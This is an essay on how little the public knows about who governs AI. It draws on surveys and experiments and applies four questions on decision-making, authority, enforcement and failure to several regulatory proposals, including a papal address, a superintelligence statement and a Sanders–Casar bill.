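According to the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 83 percent of people surveyed across 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5 percent in the Czech Republic to 49 percent in China. AI itself was much better known. Across 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 14 percent of adults had heard nothing about it.

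Fewer than 17 percent of Americans knew of any rule on AI, but this doesn't necessarily show ignorance, because the United States had no comprehensive AI law for them to know about. It had only older laws, on matters such as fraud and discrimination, that also cover AI. Czechs were covered by the European Union's AI Act, which had entered into force in August 2024, although its first bans took effect only in February 2025, just after the survey.

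In Germany, where the same Act applies, 72 percent of people had never heard of it, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*. The polling firm Forsa surveyed 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, which represents German inspection companies. In the same survey, 68 percent had little or no confidence in the government's AI policy, so at least 40 percent of respondents lacked confidence in the policy and had never heard of its main law.

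People can also be satisfied with rules they don't know about. In the 47-country survey, 43 percent thought existing laws and safeguards were sufficient, which means at least a quarter of all respondents held that view without knowing of any law or policy. Some of them may have been thinking of companies' own safeguards, which the questions also covered. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites research in which support for a law depended both on whether people knew it existed and on how they heard it described. This gives public figures a lot of opportunity to influence what people think of the rules.

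Using AI doesn't seem to close the gap, since people can become very good at writing prompts without learning who may inspect AI companies. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same 47-country survey, in which three in five people said they could use AI effectively but about half didn't feel they understood it.

Many people say they don't know enough to judge. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 US adults. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A third said they didn't have enough information to judge the rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves. Yet 80 percent wanted the federal government to have the authority to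 block a risky system. Respondents could have given that answer whether or not they knew that the government doesn't already have this authority.

Surveys seldom ask who enforces the rules on AI or what companies may decide alone. A short quiz could test whether people know that an American company does not need permission to train a more powerful model, that the White House accord of September 2026 is not legally binding, and that the European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Without such questions, researchers cannot tell how many of the people who want "more regulation" know what regulation already exists.

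Even people who know the AI Act exists may not expect it to work as it does. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, banning a few uses, placing strict duties on others and leaving most with few obligations. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,421 people to assess 48 AI systems. Participants generally considered every system moderately risky and wanted all of them regulated but none banned. Lima and colleagues think this shows support for minimum standards for all AI systems. Participants may also have chosen "moderate" as a safe guess because they had never come across most of the systems.

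### Knowledge of the technology, and what political messages do

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They asked whether language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by following predefined rules, or through a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24 percent correctly chose prediction, even though respondents could earn a little money for a right answer.

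If everyone had guessed at random, about 33 percent would have been right. Many people therefore held a mistaken idea rather than just guessing. The answer about the brain has some basis, since the brain loosely inspired the networks these models run on. Americans hold other mistaken ideas too. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, in which 45 percent thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database and 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

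These mistakes affect how people see technical control. If a chatbot read from a script, someone at the company would have written every line, and making it safe would only mean deleting the bad ones. People who think chatbots work this way might reasonably wonder why anyone wants to delay a model for safety work, and might assume that any harmful answer was deliberate.

After the knowledge questions, Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, from people who read no statement.

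| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene (64% with no statement) | Willing to sign a petition (45% with no statement) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The balanced statement increased support for intervention but made people less willing to sign anything, which is a problem for campaigners who hope that changing opinions will lead to action. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps just reading about the subject made people think that action was needed.

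The politicians in this experiment offered predictions and promises, and participants didn't learn which laws exist or who enforces them, so the results aren't evidence that information changes policy views. The effects of the politicians' framing didn't differ detectably between people who knew how AI works and people who didn't, though the experiment measured that knowledge with only one question.

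About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views. The effects had probably faded, but with roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference would be about 5 points, so a small effect could have gone undetected. A quarter of these participants had looked up a political leader's position on automation or AI. This suggests that many people actively look for elite cues on the subject, though the first survey may have prompted some of these participants to do so.

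### The ideas people reason with

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 US adults with the 100 people TIME magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023. The researchers took 20 hopes and 20 fears from the magazine's interviews and turned them into aims. Each member of the public read some of the influencers' views, imagined looking back from ten years in the future, and chose from each of ten random pairs the aim they wished society had spent money on.

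The public ranked human oversight of AI third out of 40 aims and preventing a few people from gaining too much power ninth. "Promote inclusive and democratic AI development" came 33rd. So people disliked the idea of a few people controlling AI, but gave lower priority to having a say themselves. The wording may be part of the reason, since "inclusive and democratic development" could mean anything from a referendum to a more diverse engineering team. It also competed with aims such as scientific breakthroughs, which came second. Each aim appeared in only about 165 comparisons, so a gap of a few places means little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 30.

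Moreira and colleagues found that the influencers on TIME's list talked about regulation more than members of the public did, and said this was "seemingly to deflect attention" from their interest in making money. Their data can't support that claim about motives. Only 31 percent of the people on the list worked in industry, and the others included academics and artists. TIME's reporters also asked each of them different questions in long interviews, while members of the public typed at most 350 characters about their fears or hopes. A regulator in a long interview would probably mention regulation more often than someone writing a short answer.

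When 330 members of the public described AI in their own words, 132 called it something like a tool for analysis and prediction, and 81 described a humanlike companion. Their most common fear was losing jobs. These ideas are about what AI is and what it will do to people, and someone could hold all of them without having thought about who controls it.

People who work in AI also find it hard to say who is responsible for what it does. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 44 AI professionals, 13 of them twice, in 2021 and 2023, and analysed about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets. A salesman of customer-service chatbots said that developers build on one another's work until "no one has full accountability or understanding of the whole process". Others blamed the data, the developers or whoever gave the machine its instructions. One interviewee had sat on an international organisation's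 AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on a standard, because some members were frustrated that they couldn't make the AI itself a moral agent.

The professionals also tended to leave hard choices to somebody else. A man in a senior AI policy job said his role was to explain the competing goals to the people who would have to choose between them. If insiders can't say who is responsible, the public is confused partly because of inattention and partly because, in some cases, nobody has decided who is responsible.

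Anthis and colleagues group what they heard into three debates: whether engineers should give AI rules or let it learn from data, whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to speed up or slow down. Political control came up within the third debate rather than as a separate one. An Indian data scientist compared today's AI companies to the British, who bought India's cotton cheaply, processed it in Britain and sold it back to Indians, ruining the local textile industry. The comparison is about who gains power and who loses it, and requires no technical knowledge.

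Others drew on films and television. One interviewee admired Captain Kirk of *Star Trek*, who gives the ship's computer an order and gets an answer, and contrasted him with the humans in *WALL-E*, whom he called slaves to technology. He was thinking of technical control. But the autopilot in *WALL-E* keeps people away from Earth because the head of the corporation that built the ship secretly ordered it to. The machine obeys, and the person with political control made a disastrous decision that no passenger could challenge.

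*The Terminator* has a similar reputation. Anthis and colleagues mention it, along with *Ex Machina*, as a source of the common image of AI as an advanced, humanlike machine, but they didn't measure whether either film changes what viewers believe. "Terminator" and "RoboCop" appear together in one of the groups of related words they found on Twitter. Still, films may matter less than journalists assume. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 8 percent of US adults named robots or science fiction as the first technology that came to mind when they thought about AI, and 6 percent named generative AI or language models. A film could influence what people imagine going wrong even if it isn't the first thing they think of.

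### What people conclude after hearing the arguments

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer the same questions before and after they read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups. Members of a citizens' assembly are also chosen at random, but they usually meet for longer and finish by agreeing on recommendations. Researchers could use either method to find out whether people change their minds about who should control AI once they understand the choices.

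The best-known exercises on AI have covered narrower questions. Taiwan held a national deliberation on deepfake policies, using an online platform from Stanford University. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The same year, Meta and Stanford brought together people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave.

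The two company projects partly address Pope Leo's complaint that a few people choose an AI's values, because many more people took part in choosing. But the companies picked the questions and were free to ignore the answers, so participants could advise them but had no authority over them. Discussions of how a chatbot should behave also reveal little about whether people would rather have Congress, an international agency or the companies decide what to build.

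A US survey comes closer to that question, though participants did not discuss it with one another. In July and August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland presented 1,202 adults with proposals for AI rules and arguments about them. One proposal would require AI programs used for decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care to pass a government test. Between 59 and 69 percent of respondents found the arguments against this kind of regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Majorities of Republicans and Democrats still supported the proposal, according to *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and they also supported working towards a treaty to ban weapons that fire autonomously.

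This is better evidence of settled support than an ordinary poll, because people heard the arguments against a proposal before endorsing it. It doesn't measure how much the arguments changed their minds, which would require asking the same people beforehand. They also judged whether government should act on particular uses of AI, not who should control it. Deliberation could probably change undecided people the most. In Verasight's poll, 35 percent weren't sure whether the government or the companies should have the final say when they disagree about safety.

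### Four questions for any proposal

If Congress passed a one-line law requiring Halden AI to keep its hospital-hacking model "under human control", the company's five directors could truthfully say they already comply, because they are human and they control the model. To learn whether the law had changed anything, a citizen would have to ask who decides, by what authority, how anyone enforces the decision, and what happens if the person or body in control fails.

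The table shows how they apply to Pope Leo's October address, the Statement on Superintelligence that hundreds of celebrities and scientists signed, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence.

| Question | Pope Leo | Statement on Superintelligence | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Institutions, especially international ones, that he doesn't name | Scientists and the public, with nobody to judge whether they agree | Congress on superintelligence, and a new federal department on other advanced systems |
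| By what authority? | Moral principle, with the legal basis left open | Not stated | Federal law |
| How is it enforced? | Independent oversight, with no specific powers | A prohibition with no enforcer | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |
| What if the controller fails? | People can challenge decisions and get a remedy | Not stated | Courts and later elections, as with other federal laws |

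The bill is the most complete proposal, which is also why it attracted the most precise criticism. Sanders and Casar spelled out how they define superintelligence and how much power political appointees would have, so opponents could object to both. The bill is weakest on other countries, since the United States could only seek their agreement.

Leo is the vaguest about who decides, but he has a better answer than the signatories to what happens when a decision is wrong. His answer, a right to challenge decisions, would help someone wrongly placed on a border list but would be useless after a catastrophe, so it covers misuse much better than loss of control.

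The statement leaves the most unspecified. Its prohibition would stay in place while scientists disagreed, but the signatories have not proposed who should step in if scientists broadly agreed that a system was safe and were wrong.

People who support the current arrangement should also have to answer these questions. Under the White House accord, each company decides what to build because it owns the model, and a company that ignored its own checks would face only bad publicity and perhaps an angry president. The current arrangement therefore also does poorly on the last two questions.

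A proposal can answer all four questions and still be terrible. For example, a decree could put one general in charge of every data centre, with soldiers to enforce it and a deputy to take over if he failed. The test can show people what a speaker has left out, but they still have to decide whether they like what is proposed.

### Can moral leaders leave the details to others?

People are usually uninformed about how AI is governed, rather than misinformed in the sense of believing something false. Most of the Americans who couldn't judge between the government and Anthropic said they couldn't, and surveys of awareness mainly found people who had heard of no rules, not people who were wrong about them. The criticism that vague appeals to human control leave the public misinformed would therefore usually be more accurate if it said "uninformed".

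Vague language can still produce a false belief. Someone who has heard for years that AI needs "human oversight" may see the president and six companies sign an accord with four layers of checks and conclude that the problem is solved. The accord does provide for human oversight, but the overseers work for the companies or are chosen by them, and a listener who never learned to ask who decides would have no reason to notice. Anthis and colleagues describe a related danger: when someone calls for strict regulation because superintelligence is coming, investors may take the call as news that superintelligence is coming.

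Moral leaders and citizens can set aims and leave the design of institutions to people with the relevant expertise. Most reform has worked this way. In 1891 Leo XIII wrote that a wage should be enough to support a worker who lives frugally, and he left parliaments to write the labour laws. Few people would have trusted him more if he had specified hourly rates. Pope Leo XIV likewise says he does not offer definitive opinions on very specific questions. Voters shouldn't need to design a licensing system before they can ask for hospitals to be protected from hacking.

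This seems right as long as the aim rules something out. Leo XIII's aim did, since anyone could compare a worker's pay with the price of bread and rent. "AI should stay under human control" rules out very little, since Halden's directors could obey it without changing anything. Leo XIV's complaint about a few people choosing an AI's values rules out much more, including Halden's present arrangement and most of the industry's, and it requires no knowledge of engineering or law.

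The reply also depends on who the "others" are. When the public leaves the details open, AI companies are the readiest to supply them because they have the lawyers and the technical staff. In Verasight's poll, 43 percent of Americans thought the industry's proposed rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. A speaker who leaves the drafting to others can at least say that the drafters should be people voters can remove.

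Campaign organisations have less excuse than popes or voters for lacking an enforcement plan. The Future of Life Institute has paid staff and has worked on AI for more than a decade, so it could have published a plan alongside its one-sentence statement without asking signatories such as Prince Harry to endorse the plan. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, published five months later, included part of such a plan.
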